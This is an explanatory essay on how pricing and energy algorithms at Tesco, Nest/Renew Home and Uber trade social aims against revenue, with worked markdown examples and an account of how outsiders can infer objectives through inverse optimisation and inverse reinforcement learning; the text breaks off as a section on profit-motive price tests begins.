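# When pricing and energy algorithms balance social aims against revenue, and how outsiders can check

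## Three systems with two aims each

Pricing and scheduling algorithms set prices, or decide when devices run, far more often than staff could by hand. Supermarkets use them to mark down food near its expiry date, energy companies use them to move household electricity use away from strained hours, and ride-hailing companies use them to set fares. The operators expect these programs to earn or save money. They also tell the public that the programs do some wider good, such as reducing food waste or making sure that a car turns up. These two aims sometimes conflict, so the operator has to decide how much of one to give up for the other and write that decision into the software. Customers, drivers and regulators rarely see what the operator decided or whether it has changed since.

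### A discount, a thermostat and a fare

A markdown engine decides how far a shop should cut the price of goods that are about to leave the shelf. Tesco, the largest grocer in the UK, runs one in all its UK stores. Aleksandar Kolev, Ross Hart and Ekaterina Arafailova of Tesco describe a system in which a forecasting model estimates how many items will sell at each possible price and an optimiser then picks a series of discounts. Fresh food goes through three price cuts, starting 24 to 48 hours before its sell-by date. The revenue aim is to earn something from stock that would otherwise bring in nothing, and the social aim is to reduce waste. Tesco reports 5% fewer fresh items going to waste, along with revenue gains of 1.5% to 13% across food and other lines. Markdown software need not have a waste aim. Walmart's system, the subject of *A Multiobjective Optimization for Clearance in Walmart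 Brick-and-Mortar Stores*, aims to clear excess stock by a set date, discount no more than that requires, and spend less on relabelling. Tesco's formal objectives are nearly identical. Waste matters when the stock is food, because food that a shop fails to sell by its date may have to be thrown away, unlike an unsold jumper.

Demand response means getting customers to shift or reduce their electricity use when the grid needs it, either by paying them or by automating their devices. Energy Shift, a feature of Google's Nest thermostats in American homes, does this with heating and cooling. Google announced it in 2021, and it is now run by Renew Home, a company Google spun out in 2024. *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Renew Home has since become Everyday Electric. (A virtual power plant is a large number of home devices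 that one operator coordinates to relieve the grid much as a power station would.) The program uses the household's electricity tariff, signals from energy companies and estimates of how clean the power is to decide when to change the thermostat's target temperature, and by how much. Ben Brown, the company's chief executive, gave an example in Marketplace's *smart thermostats and virtual power plants make the most of excess energy* (2024): a house normally kept at 69 degrees Fahrenheit cools to 68 while power is cheap, then drifts back to 69 when the price doubles half an hour later.

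In *Take charge of your energy use*, Renew Home promises households "cheaper and cleaner" energy without charging them for the service, because energy providers support the company instead. Some of the money for such programmes comes from wholesale markets. Costo explains in a University of Chicago article that a 2011 federal rule, Order 745, requires those markets to pay the same price for reduced demand as for generation. Companies with large data centres have also begun to pay. Brown argued in Latitude Media's *an alternative vision of residential flexibility for data centers* that the household's experience should stay the same whoever funds the rewards. That may well be true of comfort, but it is less clearly true of when households are asked to cut or shift their use, since a funder that needs lower demand at six in the evening has little reason to pay for a shift at noon.

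A program prices each ride-hailing trip separately. Uber raises fares when requests exceed available drivers, a practice called surge pricing. It lists driver availability and rider demand as the main inputs and also uses forecast market conditions. Uber says its aim is reliability. It argues that higher fares draw drivers to busy areas and persuade some riders to wait, and that without them riders would wait longer or get no ride. Passengers provide the revenue. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) explains that the company fixes the rider's price before the rider requests the car, while the driver's pay depends partly on the distance to the pickup. The share of the fare that Uber keeps, its take rate, therefore varies from trip to trip.

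### How a program weighs one aim against another

An objective function is the quantity that a system's builders have set it to make as large or as small as possible. For a markdown engine with two aims it might be

score = revenue − w × (number of items thrown away)

and the program picks the discount with the highest score. The number w is a weight: it sets how much one aim counts against another. If w is 60p, the program will give up as much as 60p of revenue to save one item from the bin. If w is zero, the program ignores waste unless selling the item also brings in more money.

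The mathematics does not determine what belongs in the score. *Customer Focused Price Optimisation*, a study of how Tesco should price general merchandise online, lists among its open problems whether the company should maximise sales volume, profit, profit margin or conversion rates (the share of visitors who buy).

A constraint is a limit that the system must respect whatever its objective, such as a maximum discount. Uber caps surge pricing in an area during major emergencies. Constraints can also rank one aim above another. For households also enrolled in Rush Hour Rewards, a programme that Nest runs with utilities, signals from that programme take priority over every other kind of Energy Shift, according to a footnote in Google's *Supporting a Clean Energy Future with Nest Renew* (2021). Even a forecast of very dirty power therefore cannot override them.

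A constraint can have the same effect as a weight. Suppose a shop drops the waste term from its program's score and instead sets a rule that no more than 5% of items may expire. Staying under the limit lowers revenue, and the revenue lost on the last item saved acts as a weight on waste. Economists call it the shadow price of the constraint. No one sets this weight directly, and it changes from day to day with stock and demand.

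On a chart with revenue on one axis and waste on the other, each combination the shop could reach is a point. The trade-off curve, also known as the Pareto frontier, is the edge of the region these points fill. On the curve, the shop cannot cut waste further without losing revenue, or raise revenue without wasting more. Changing the weight moves the program along the curve.

### The stated aim, the coded objective and the revealed objective

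A system's stated aim is the purpose its operator gives the public. Its coded objective is the objective function, weights and constraints in the software. Its revealed objective is the one that best explains the decisions an observer sees. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar distinction between the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system then does. The difference that matters for companies is that CSET's first level is what a designer wants, whereas a stated aim is a public statement that marketing staff may have written without consulting the designers. Uber's explanation of surge pricing includes a notice that the company may test pricing in ways the explanation does not describe.

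The stated aim, the coded objective and the revealed objective can all differ without anyone lying. Suppose a supermarket announces that its markdowns exist to prevent waste, and its code uses the score above with w at 60p. Ten loaves are left, and the program can charge £1.50 or £1.00. Six would actually sell at the higher price and eight at the lower, so £1.00 is the better choice, scoring £6.80 against £6.60. But the forecasting model wrongly predicts seven sales at £1.50, and the program picks £1.50. An observer who knows the true demand will work out that only a weight of 50p or less could justify that price. The stated aim puts waste first, the coded objective values a saved loaf at 60p, and the revealed objective values it at somewhere between nothing and 50p. The observer can't narrow that range from this decision alone.

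### Five places to change the balance

A reweighting is a change after launch in how much each aim counts. An operator can make one in at least five places.

1. The weight itself. The nearest public example is a change that Uber announced in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, confirmed that the company would cut discounts for riders in order to subsidise drivers, as reported by 顏 (2026), in *搭Uber要變貴了！執行長證實將減少乘客優惠補貼司機*. Drivers were scarce and profit had fallen short of expectations. Anyone can see that low fares now count for less against a supply of drivers, though the announcement leaves open whether engineers changed a number in the fare software or managers only moved a promotions budget.

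2. A constraint. Tesco's data scientists report that they favoured lower prices and less waste over revenue in fresh food by "tuning the optimiser's constraints". An operator could tune the same limits the other way, and the objective function would read exactly as before.

3. A forecast or other input that feeds the optimiser. In 2021 Google described thermostats that respond to a forecast of marginal emissions, the emissions caused by using one more unit of electricity at a given time. An undated help page from Google lists separate options for cleaner and for cheaper energy. By August 2026, Renew Home's *All about Energy Shift* described "Standard savings" shifts, on by default, that "can now happen for two reasons": an energy company signals that the grid is under stress, or the available power is less clean. One switch covers both. The year before, Renew Home (2025) had invited energy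 providers to notify its platform of grid constraints and price increases, and Renew Home's *Energy Shift Capacity* (2025) argued that providers should pay for the capacity that these everyday shifts supply. Stressed hours are often dirty hours too, so the new trigger may have cost the climate very little. The wording alone cannot settle that.

4. The definition of the reported measure. Tesco's *Food Waste* counts food sent to anaerobic digestion, which turns it into biogas, as waste, but leaves out food sent to animal feed, sold to staff or donated. In 2024 the company found that food it had believed was going to animal feed was in fact going to digestion. Its claimed cut in waste for 2022/23 fell from 45% to 18%, according to Lorains, in *Update on our progress to halve food waste*. That was a correction, and Tesco published it. It still shows how far one category can move the headline.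 The Grocer later reported that Tesco had missed its target of halving waste by the end of 2025, with a cut of 24%, and had put the date back to 2030. Uber's take rate depends on a definition as well: the company's figure of around 20% in the United States leaves out insurance, which by its own account made up 31% of the average fare in California in December 2025. And Renew Home (2026) proposes to measure its reductions with data from the devices and randomised trials, in place of electricity meters and historical baselines (estimates of what a customer would have consumed anyway). Randomised trials may well be the more accurate method. A new definition changes behaviour only where managers or software steer by the figure, but targets and payments are a strong reason to steer by it.

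5. The set of products or customers covered. Tesco's engine cut waste and raised revenue in fresh food. In seasonal food, such as Easter eggs, it raised revenue and left waste where it was, and in clothing and general merchandise the team reports its success in revenue alone. If the company extended the system to more seasonal lines and fewer fresh ones, the average markdown would do less about waste, with every weight untouched.

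Only a new weight looks like a change of goal, because a weight's only function is to rank the aims. The other changes have ordinary reasons. A company caps discounts to protect margins, retrains a forecast to make it more accurate, changes a definition to follow a reporting standard, and adds products as the business grows. The staff who make such a change may not notice that they have shifted the balance between the aims, and the company can truthfully say that its objective hasn't changed since launch. An auditor who compares only the weight before and after will also miss the shift.

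### When both aims improve together

An operator can sometimes advance the social aim without losing money. *Dynamic expiration date-based discounting of fresh food products* (Haijema, Duijvestijn and colleagues, 2026) models a retailer that maximises profit and places no value on avoiding waste for its own sake. When that retailer could discount items in their last two days of shelf life, its profit rose by 3.8% on average compared with never discounting, and waste fell from 5.6% to 3.6%. A shop that has been discounting badly is inside the trade-off curve, so it can reduce waste and make more money at the same time.

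So a company can report that both figures improved even if it gave the social aim no weight. The two aims start to conflict at the curve. For a single product, Kolev, Hart and Arafailova explain that once the price is below the one that brings in the most revenue, each further cut reduces waste but also reduces revenue, which is why they call the decision "always a trade-off between waste and revenue". They say they favoured waste reduction in fresh food, which amounts to claiming that they cut prices past that point. The best evidence would be the amount of revenue Tesco gave up, but they don't report it.

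In the other two systems, the two aims also agree some of the time. Google observed in 2021 that peak hours typically bring high costs and often high emissions, and in those hours a single thermostat adjustment can reduce both. The aims conflict when cheap power is dirty, as it can be at night on a grid that runs on coal. A surge fare that brings out enough drivers to meet demand helps riders get a car and earns Uber money. Raising the fare further may still earn more from the riders who remain, but it does not improve reliability.

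### What outsiders can get hold of

Outsiders can use mathematical models to work out what a given objective would lead to. This requires assumptions about how customers behave, but no access to the operator. Company reports contain only what the operator chooses to publish. Metered records, which utilities and device owners hold, show how much electricity a home used, but not what it would have used otherwise. Economists can infer an objective from a program's decisions if they have many decisions and know what information the program had when it made each one, but usually only the operator has both.

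Outsiders can run tests with little more than ordinary accounts and enough volunteers. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* used this method and found that Uber and Lyft quoted people very different prices for the same rides. Uber replied that the requests came at different moments, and that a screenshot records the time only to the minute while fares can change within seconds. Drivers can also use their own pay records, which can cover years of trips, if they can get them from the platform and pool them. An outsider needs a cooperative operator, a disclosure law or a court order to read the coded objective itself, and has to ask for the constraints, forecasts and definitions as well as the weight.

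## Models of the trade-off between waste and revenue

For one product on its last day, it takes only a few lines to work out which price follows from a given objective.

### Twenty packs on their last day

A shop has 20 packs left and must throw away any that remain at closing time. At a price of p pounds it sells 30 − 10p packs, so each price cut of 10 pence sells one more. It has already paid for the stock, so only revenue and waste matter. Revenue is p × (30 − 10p), which is highest at a price of £1.50, when the shop sells 15 packs for £22.50 and wastes 5.

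Now suppose the program uses the markdown score introduced earlier, which subtracts a charge of w pounds for each wasted pack. Each sale brings in the price and also avoids the charge, so it adds p + w to the score. Apart from a fixed amount that no price can change, the program is maximising (p + w) × (30 − 10p). That expression is zero when p = −w and again when p = 3, and its peak lies halfway between:

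best price = 1.50 − w/2

With the weight w at 20p, the program charges £1.40, takes £22.40 and wastes 4 packs. With w at £1, it charges £1.00, takes £20.00 and wastes none. Raising w further, even to £50, would give the same result, because all 20 packs already sell at £1.00 and a further price cut would only lose money.

| Price | Packs sold | Packs wasted | Revenue | Revenue lost by saving one more pack |
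|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1.50 | 15 | 5 | £22.50 | – |
| £1.40 | 16 | 4 | £22.40 | £0.10 |
| £1.30 | 17 | 3 | £22.10 | £0.30 |
| £1.20 | 18 | 2 | £21.60 | £0.50 |
| £1.10 | 19 | 1 | £20.90 | £0.70 |
| £1.00 | 20 | 0 | £20.00 | £0.90 |

Saving the first pack from waste costs the shop 10p in revenue, and saving the last costs 90p. To sell one more pack, the shop has to cut the price of all the packs it would have sold anyway. Cutting the price from £1.50 to £1.40 brings in £1.40 for the extra pack but takes 10p off each of the other 15, a net loss of 10p. Cutting it from £1.10 to £1.00 brings in £1.00 but takes 10p off each of the other 19, a net loss of 90p.

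A small price cut to reduce waste therefore loses very little revenue. A shop that lowers its price to £1.40 cuts its waste by a fifth and gives up less than half a percent of its revenue. A shop that lowers its price to £1.00 gives up 25 times as much revenue, yet both can truthfully say that they accept lower revenue in order to waste less.

### A weight, a cap or a ranking

To account for waste, the operator can have the program subtract a charge from revenue for each wasted pack. Engineers call this a weighted sum. The operator could instead cap waste at 4 packs and let the program maximise revenue within that limit. Or it could rank the aims strictly, so that the program pursues the top one as far as possible and uses the other only to break ties.

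On the day described above, a weight of 20p and a cap of 4 packs both give a price of £1.40, so an observer could not tell them apart. They give different prices when demand changes. Suppose the shop starts each day with 20 packs and, at a price of £p, sells 26 − 10p packs on a slow day and 34 − 10p on a busy one.

| | Revenue only | Weight of 20p | Cap of 4 packs | Waste ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
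| Slow day | £1.30, 7 wasted | £1.20, 6 wasted | £1.00, 4 wasted | £0.60, none wasted |
| Ordinary day | £1.50, 5 wasted | £1.40, 4 wasted | £1.40, 4 wasted | £1.00, none wasted |
| Busy day | £1.70, 3 wasted | £1.60, 2 wasted | £1.70, 3 wasted | £1.40, none wasted |
| Revenue over the three days | £68.30 | £68.00 | £67.30 | £60.00 |

On the slow day the cap forces the price down to £1.00, and saving the last pack costs 50p, so a program with a weight of 20p would not cut the price that far. On the busy day waste is already under the limit, so the cap does not reduce it further. Over the three days the cap saves four packs at a cost of £1.00. Saving two packs on one day and one on each of the others would have cost only 60p, and a slightly higher weight pushes the program towards that kind of even spread. The advantage of a cap is that someone can count what is in the bin to check that it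 was kept.

A strict ranking is the bluntest of these methods. If reducing waste ranks first, the program gives up £4.90 of a possible £16.90 in revenue on the slow day to clear the shelf. If revenue ranks first, the waste aim never affects the price, because only one price earns the most and there is never a tie to break. An operator could therefore sincerely list waste reduction as its second priority and still charge the same prices as a shop that ignored waste.

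### Models that also choose the order

The 20-pack shop has already bought its stock. In Hasiloglu-Ciftciler and Kaya's *Dynamic inventory control and pricing strategies for perishable products* (2025), the program also sets the order quantity. The paper models a bakery item that keeps for two days and has ten potential customers a day. The values customers place on a fresh item are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they value a day-old item at 60% of that. The shop pays 0.2 per item. These numbers are illustrative, not taken from a real bakery. The program uses dynamic programming, which chooses today's prices and order quantity by also taking into account their effect on the stock left for tomorrow.

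The model puts a weight between 0 and 1 on profit and the remainder on waste. With fixed prices, a program that puts all the weight on profit earns 1.330 a day and wastes 0.636 items. At equal weights it earns 1.208 and wastes 0.084, which is 87% less waste for 9% less profit. If the program can also vary the price of day-old items with the number on the shelf, equal weights cut waste by 94% and profit by less than 4%. A program that puts all the weight on waste orders nothing, because that reduces waste to zero.

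Giving profit and waste equal weights penalizes waste heavily here, because it amounts to a charge of 1 for each wasted item. That is the most any customer would pay for a fresh one and five times what the shop paid. The model also multiplies the weight on waste by a separate cost per wasted item. When Hasiloglu-Ciftciler and Kaya reduced that cost from 1 to 0.1, a weight of 0.1 on profit gave the same profit and waste as equal weights had before. So the public would learn very little from a company's weights unless the company also disclosed the units.

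Changing a weight does not always change what the shop does, because items come in whole numbers and the model's prices move in steps of 0.05. In the fixed-price version, raising the weight on profit from 0.6 to 0.7 made no difference, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 doubled the waste. *Dynamic inventory sharing, ordering, and pricing strategies for perishable foods*, by the same researchers, adds a second branch. In that model, putting more weight on waste leads to deeper discounts and to more old stock being moved to the branch where it is more likely to sell.

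### When to discount, and by how much

Haijema and colleagues keep the ordering rule fixed and study only when to discount and by how much. Their standard product costs the shop €1.75, sells for €2.50 and keeps for four days. Half the customers take the oldest pack and half take the freshest. Each day the program can discount packs with one or two days left by up to 40%. Compared with never discounting, the best policy for this product raises profit by 1.6% and cuts waste from 4.4% to 3.0%.

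The profit that this program maximises includes a disposal cost of 10 cents a pack. Haijema and colleagues point out that raising this cost reduces waste. A disposal cost can therefore act as a weight on waste, even though it looks like ordinary bookkeeping. In their model, a shop that uses one fixed last-day discount earns most with a 5% discount and wastes 3.9% of its stock. Capping waste at 2.5% would cost the shop 1% of its profit. A 35% discount, which they often see in Dutch supermarkets, would reduce waste to 1.8% and cost about 2.5% of profit. As in the 20-pack shop, each further cut in waste costs more than the one before.

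A 35% sticker might therefore mean that a supermarket is willing to give up profit to reduce waste, or that nobody has worked out the best discount. Supply chain managers at a few large retailers told the researchers that little is known about which discount level is best and wondered whether their own discounts were too high. Their store managers notice discarded food more easily than lost profit.

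### Which pack is easiest to reach

*Displaying and Discounting Perishables* (Atan, Honhon and Pan, 2025) adds shelf layout. Some shoppers in the model take whichever acceptable pack is easiest to reach, so the retailer can steer them by putting old or fresh stock in front. The retailer also chooses how much to order, how large a discount to offer and when to start it. Compared with making both ages equally easy to reach and offering no discount, the best combination raises profit by 6.01% and cuts relative waste by 21.24% on average. These averages come from thousands of simulated scenarios, according to *Smarter Shelf Strategy Can Boost Retail Profits and Cut Food Waste* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the journal.

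Atan and colleagues prove an exact rule for a simplified case in which nothing sells out. The retailer should put old packs at the front of the shelf if throwing one away costs more than the discount on it plus the cost of keeping a fresh pack for another cycle. If the discount is 30p and keeping a fresh pack costs 5p, old packs should go in front once disposal costs more than 35p per pack. A charge for waste would add to the disposal cost, so a new weight on waste could change which packs go in front without changing any price.

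Atan says in the press release that "Retailers don't have to choose between profitability and sustainability." That is true only while a shop is inside its trade-off curve, where it can still increase profit and reduce waste together. According to the same release, the most profitable policy for cheap food that goes stale quickly, such as fresh bread, can be to clear the shelf whenever new stock arrives. In those cases the retailer does have to choose, because maximizing profit means throwing away edible bread.

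### Customers who wait for the discount

None of the models so far includes customers who plan ahead. If a shop marks food down at seven every evening, some regulars will learn to come at seven. Others will buy food at a discount today that they would have bought at full price tomorrow. Either way, some of the revenue from the markdown replaces revenue from full-price sales.

Suppose a pack costs the shop 80p and sells for £1.50 fresh, and last night's leftovers would sell for 50p. If the buyer of a leftover pack would otherwise have bought nothing, the shop gains 50p. If the buyer would otherwise have bought a fresh pack the next day, the shop gains 50p but loses a 70p profit, leaving it 20p worse off. Once more than about 71% of leftover buyers would otherwise have bought fresh, a shop interested only in profit does better to throw the leftovers away. If the program added a penalty of more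 than 20p for each wasted pack, it would discount the leftovers even if every buyer would otherwise have bought fresh.

In *Joint inventory and markdown management for perishable goods with strategic consumer behavior*, Hu, Shum and Yu (2016) model this trade-off for a shop that decides each day what to do with its leftovers and how much fresh stock to order. The most profitable policy is to discount every leftover item if there are more than a certain number, and destroy them all if there are fewer. The first few discounted items displace the full-price sales that were most likely to happen, and later ones displace less certain sales. Discounting a small surplus would therefore sacrifice the most likely full-price sales for little benefit.

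The problem came from a local bakery chain, according to an article by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Yu works. The article recommends the rule as a way to both reduce waste and maximise returns. For the same orders, a shop that follows the rule throws away less than one that destroys all its leftovers, but more than one that discounts them all. The researchers also advise shops to order less fresh stock whenever they discount, which should prevent some of the next day's waste.

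### Retailers who order more

Retailers respond to discounts too. When leftovers sell better, overstocking costs less, and a profit-maximising shop will order more.

With the same prices, the shop loses a 70p margin each time it runs out of a pack that someone wanted. If leftovers are worth nothing, it loses 80p on each unsold pack. To maximise profit, it should then order enough to meet demand on 70 ÷ (70 + 80), or 47%, of days. If leftovers sell for 50p, it loses only 30p on each and should order enough to meet demand on 70% of days. It would not have bought some of the food it later marks down without the markdown system.

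Atan and colleagues prove that a retailer that can predict its customers perfectly wastes nothing. If it also sells old stock beside fresh, it deliberately orders more than it can sell before the next delivery, so that it can sell the rest as old stock. Selling those packs saves no food, because the retailer ordered them for that purpose. A company that counts every marked-down item it sells as food saved will therefore overstate what its system achieves.

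A shop that can adjust its prices can order more stock and still waste less. In Hasiloglu-Ciftciler and Kaya's model, when the two aims are weighted equally, a shop with three day-old items and fixed prices orders no fresh ones. A shop that can adjust the price of the old items orders three, yet its average waste is lower, because one program sets the price and the order together and can account for how the extra stock will sell.

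A supermarket may use one system to set discounts and another to forecast demand and place orders. If the forecast treats discounted sales as ordinary demand, the shop will order too much, discount the surplus, record strong sales and order too much again. *Discounted Sales of Expiring Perishables* (2026) examines a major European grocer that tries to avoid this by counting only a fixed share of its discounted sales as ordinary demand, whatever the size of the discount. The study confirms that discounted sales affect forecast accuracy and that the effect varies by product, so a single share will be too high for some products and too low for others.

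Haijema and colleagues leave discount-driven sales out of their order rule for the same reason, to avoid a "self-reinforcing cycle of continued discounting". In their standard case, the shop orders up to a target of 12 packs, and the best discounting policy reduces waste from 4.4% to 3.0%. Raising the target to 13 under the same policy removes most of that gain, with waste at 4.2%. With a target of 11 and no discounts, waste is 2.8%, and profit is slightly higher than with 12 packs and the best discounts. But a smaller target leaves shelves emptier, and Haijema and colleagues keep the target fixed because customers who find too many gaps will shop elsewhere. Their retailer therefore has a third aim, availability, which has no weight in the objective function but can affect waste as much as the discounts do.

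### From a simulated shop to a real one

The size of a simulated gain depends heavily on the baseline. Haijema and colleagues found an average profit gain of 3.8% over never discounting, but only 1.7% over the best fixed last-day discount. Many supermarkets already offer a fixed discount, so the smaller figure is closer to what they could gain. Atan, Honhon and Pan's figures of 6.01% and 21.24% are also relative to a shop without discounts.

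The averages also need careful reading, because they depend on which cases the researchers chose. Haijema and colleagues ran 17 experiments, each a standard case or a variant with one assumption changed, and used no data from shops. In the variant where every customer takes the freshest pack, discounting raises profit by 28%. Without that experiment, the average gain falls from 3.8% to 2.3%. If every customer takes the oldest pack, discounting gains nothing. To predict the gain for a particular chain, researchers would have to measure how its customers pick from the shelf, how they respond to discounts, and how many learn to wait for them.

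Even with good measurements, a deployed program is unlikely to find the best policy exactly. Hasiloglu-Ciftciler and Kaya needed 7.4 hours of computing to solve one version of their model for ten customers and a single product, and about 140 hours for twenty customers. Haijema and colleagues looked for a simple rule that would reproduce their best discounts but did not find one. A supermarket that prices thousands of products every day has to approximate, and may set prices too high or too low as a result. An outsider could mistake a price that is too high for a sign that the program gives little weight to reducing waste, as with the faulty forecast for the loaves.

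## Working back from decisions to the objective

A shop picks a weight, and its markdown engine turns that weight into a price. Inverse optimisation is the mathematics an outsider needs to work back from the price to the weight. It starts from decisions and looks for an objective under which they would have been the best available.

Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, a survey of the field, divide the work into two stages. The investigator first writes a forward model, which is a guess at the problem the operator was solving. It consists of a score f(x, θ), in which x is the decision and θ stands for the unknown numbers, and a set X of decisions that the constraints allow. The investigator then looks for every θ that makes the observed decision, written x̂, the best choice in X. Chan and colleagues call the result the inverse-feasible set:

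{ θ : no x in X scores better than x̂ }

For the markdown engine, x is the price, θ is the weight w on waste, and X is the list of prices the program may charge. The score also depends on how many packs would sell at each price, so the investigator needs a model of demand before starting.

A single decision usually leaves many values of θ in the set. Investigators who want one number often take the value closest to an initial guess, so the guess partly determines the answer. More decisions can shrink the set, because the true θ has to fit all of them. With real data there may be no θ that fits every decision exactly, in which case investigators choose the one with the smallest average misfit.

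### The 20 packs in reverse

The shop with 20 packs sells 30 − 10p of them at a price of p pounds. If prices move in steps of 10 pence, cutting the price from £1.50 to £1.40 saves one pack and loses 10 pence of revenue, and the next cut saves another pack and loses 30 pence. A program that stops at £1.40 must value a saved pack at somewhere between 10 and 30 pence, but an outsider can't narrow that range from the price alone.

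| Price charged | Weights that explain it on an ordinary day (30 − 10p) | Weights that explain it with one more buyer (31 − 10p) |
|---|---|---|
| £1.50 | 0 to 10p | 0 to 20p |
| £1.40 | 10p to 30p | 20p to 40p |
| £1.30 | 30p to 50p | 40p to 60p |
| £1.20 | 50p to 70p | 60p to 80p |
| £1.10 | 70p to 90p | 80p or more |
| £1.00 | 90p or more | none |

A hundred more ordinary days would not narrow the range for w, because the price would be £1.40 every time. A day with one more buyer would narrow it. If the program charges £1.50 that day, w is at most 20p, and the two days together put it between 10p and 20p. Bigger changes in demand don't necessarily narrow the range more. The slow and busy days used earlier to compare weights with caps had four fewer and four more buyers. If w is 20p, the prices on those days again show only that it is between 10p and 30p. They do show whether the shop uses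 a weight or a cap, because the two lead to different prices on those days.

On some days, an outsider can learn very little about w from the price. A price of £1.00 sets no upper limit on w, because the shop already sells everything at that price. If the shop starts with 15 packs or fewer, it can sell them all without going below the price that earns the most, so the price is the same for every w.

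These ranges are right only if the investigator knows the constraints. Suppose the shop has set its program never to charge less than £1.40. A program with a weight of £5 would then charge £1.40, and an investigator who did not know about this minimum would conclude that w was at most 30p. Chan and colleagues report that, for linear models, researchers generally estimate either the objective, taking the constraints as known, or the constraints, taking the objective as known.

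### Other explanations for the same price

Even an investigator who knows the constraints and has years of prices can confuse a weight on waste with something else.

Prices that seem to reflect a concern about waste may instead reflect the cost of disposal. A shop that puts a weight of 20p on each wasted pack and has free disposal will charge the same as a shop that ignores waste but pays a contractor 20p a pack, whatever the stock or demand. An outsider could therefore distinguish the two shops by seeing the contractor's invoice, but not by collecting more prices.

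A changed forecast can look like a changed weight. If demand is a − 10p, where a is 30 on an ordinary day, and there is plenty of stock, the best price is a/20 − w/2. If the price drops from £1.40 to £1.30, the operator may have raised w from 20p to 40p, or the forecast may have fallen by two sales at every price. Records of actual sales do not show which change occurred, because the program set the price using forecast sales. A forecast that is always two packs too low has exactly the same effect on these prices as an extra 20p of weight.

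Low prices can also come from concern for customers or from an interest in their future spending. A program that counts each customer served as worth 20p in itself maximises (p + 0.20) × (30 − 10p). So does a program that adds 20p per sale for expected later profit from returning buyers. Both charge £1.40, as does the program with a 20p weight on waste. Similarly, low fares in a new city don't show whether a ride-hailing company wants people to have affordable rides or wants them to get used to its app.

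### When behaviour identifies the objective

Computer scientists study the puzzle about future profit in a field called inverse reinforcement learning. In their models, an agent moves through a series of states, earns a reward for each action, and chooses its actions based on their total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. In a shop, the state might be the number of packs on the shelf, and the action might be setting the price. The researchers ask whether unlimited observation of the agent would single out one reward function, a question they call identification.

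Decisions alone generally do not identify the objective, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes no decision. And two rewards that differ in more important ways may still make the same behaviour optimal. The markdown score fixes the weight on revenue at one, which avoids the first two problems but not the third.

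Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much this leaves open. Their agent randomises, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. That helps the observer, because the frequencies show how close each rejected action came to being chosen. Their first theorem shows that it does not help enough. The observer can assign any value v(s) to each state s, meaning the total reward the agent expects from there on, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed behaviour:

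f(s, x) = λ log π(x|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here π(x|s) is the probability that the agent takes action x in state s, λ sets how much it randomises, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. A shop with 20 possible stock levels and six possible prices has 120 unknown rewards, one for each combination. An observer can learn only 100 independent numbers from the shop's behaviour, because the six price probabilities at each stock level must add up to one. This leaves 20 degrees of freedom in the rewards, however long the observer watches.

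Their second theorem shows that if two settings differ enough in how much the future counts or in how actions lead to new states, at most one reward function fits behaviour in both, up to an added constant that affects no decision. For the shop with low prices, the second setting could be a branch that is about to close. Repeat custom is worth nothing there, so a program that cuts prices only to win repeat custom should stop, while one whose objective includes customers' savings should continue. If no reward function fits both settings, either the objective differs between them or the investigator's model is wrong.

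The theorem assumes that the observer knows how much the decision-maker discounts the future, the amount of randomness, and how each action affects the next state. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in measuring behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that when the settings don't differ in the right way, some reward functions that fit both lead to poor decisions in a third. An investigator could then explain all of a company's past prices and still mispredict how it would respond to a new tax on waste.

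### Several aims and noisy decisions

A chain may let its branches or regions use different weights. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, show that an investigator who overlooks such differences can infer the opposite of the true objective. In their example, many decision-makers want to keep two quantities small, and constraints confine their choices to a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). Those who care more about the first quantity choose points near (−0.2, 1.2), while those who care more about the second choose points near (1.2, −0.2).

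An investigator who assumes that everyone has the same aim will treat differences between decisions as noise and average them out. The average is (0.375, 0.375), which is inside the triangle, and a linear objective can make an interior point optimal only if it gives both quantities zero weight. If the investigator therefore insists on a point at the edge, the best-fitting one is (0.5, 0.5). The objective that explains this point is to make the two quantities as large as possible, although everyone wanted them small.

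Dong and Zeng assume that each decision is close to the trade-off curve, without assuming where on the curve it is. For any guess at the aims, their method runs through a list of possible weights, finds the best decision for each, and measures how far every observed decision is from the nearest of these best decisions. It adjusts the guess to shrink the distances. At the end, each observed decision has a matching weight, and the matched weights provide an estimate of how weights vary across the population.

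Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Inverse Multiobjective Optimization Through Online Learning*, tested a version that learns from one decision at a time. They simulated 1,000 decision-makers with two aims and evenly spread weights, then added a random error of up to 0.5 to each of the two numbers in a decision. The method tried 41 possible weights. In the run they plotted, the recovered trade-off curve almost matched the true one, and the inferred weights were roughly evenly spread except at the two ends. There, decision-makers with different weights made nearly the same decisions because the constraints left them little room. Dong and Zeng call this a "bound effect" and consider it an essential challenge in practice. The same effect occurs in the 20-pack shop at £1.00, where no waste is left to prevent.

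The task was also easier because the method already had the exact constraints and had to estimate only some of the coefficients in the two aims. In a second test, on simulated investors who trade off risk against return, the error in the estimated returns was 0.127 when the method tried 6 or 11 possible weights and 0.009 when it tried 41.

An investigator studying a real organisation also has to estimate what each decision would achieve. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) describes how to do this for a welfare programme that ranked households. The researchers first estimated how much the programme would change each household's consumption, child health and school attendance. They then looked for the values on these outcomes, and on different types of household, that would produce the observed ranking. A ranking provides more information than a single price because it shows which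 of any two households came first. But if officials expected different effects than the researchers estimated, the inferred values could be wrong, just as a hidden forecast can distort an inferred weight.

### Checking prices against the profit motive

An investigator who cannot recover the weights can ask the narrower question of whether a seller interested only in its own profit would have set these prices. Economists have developed such tests because they worry that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high together without their owners communicating.

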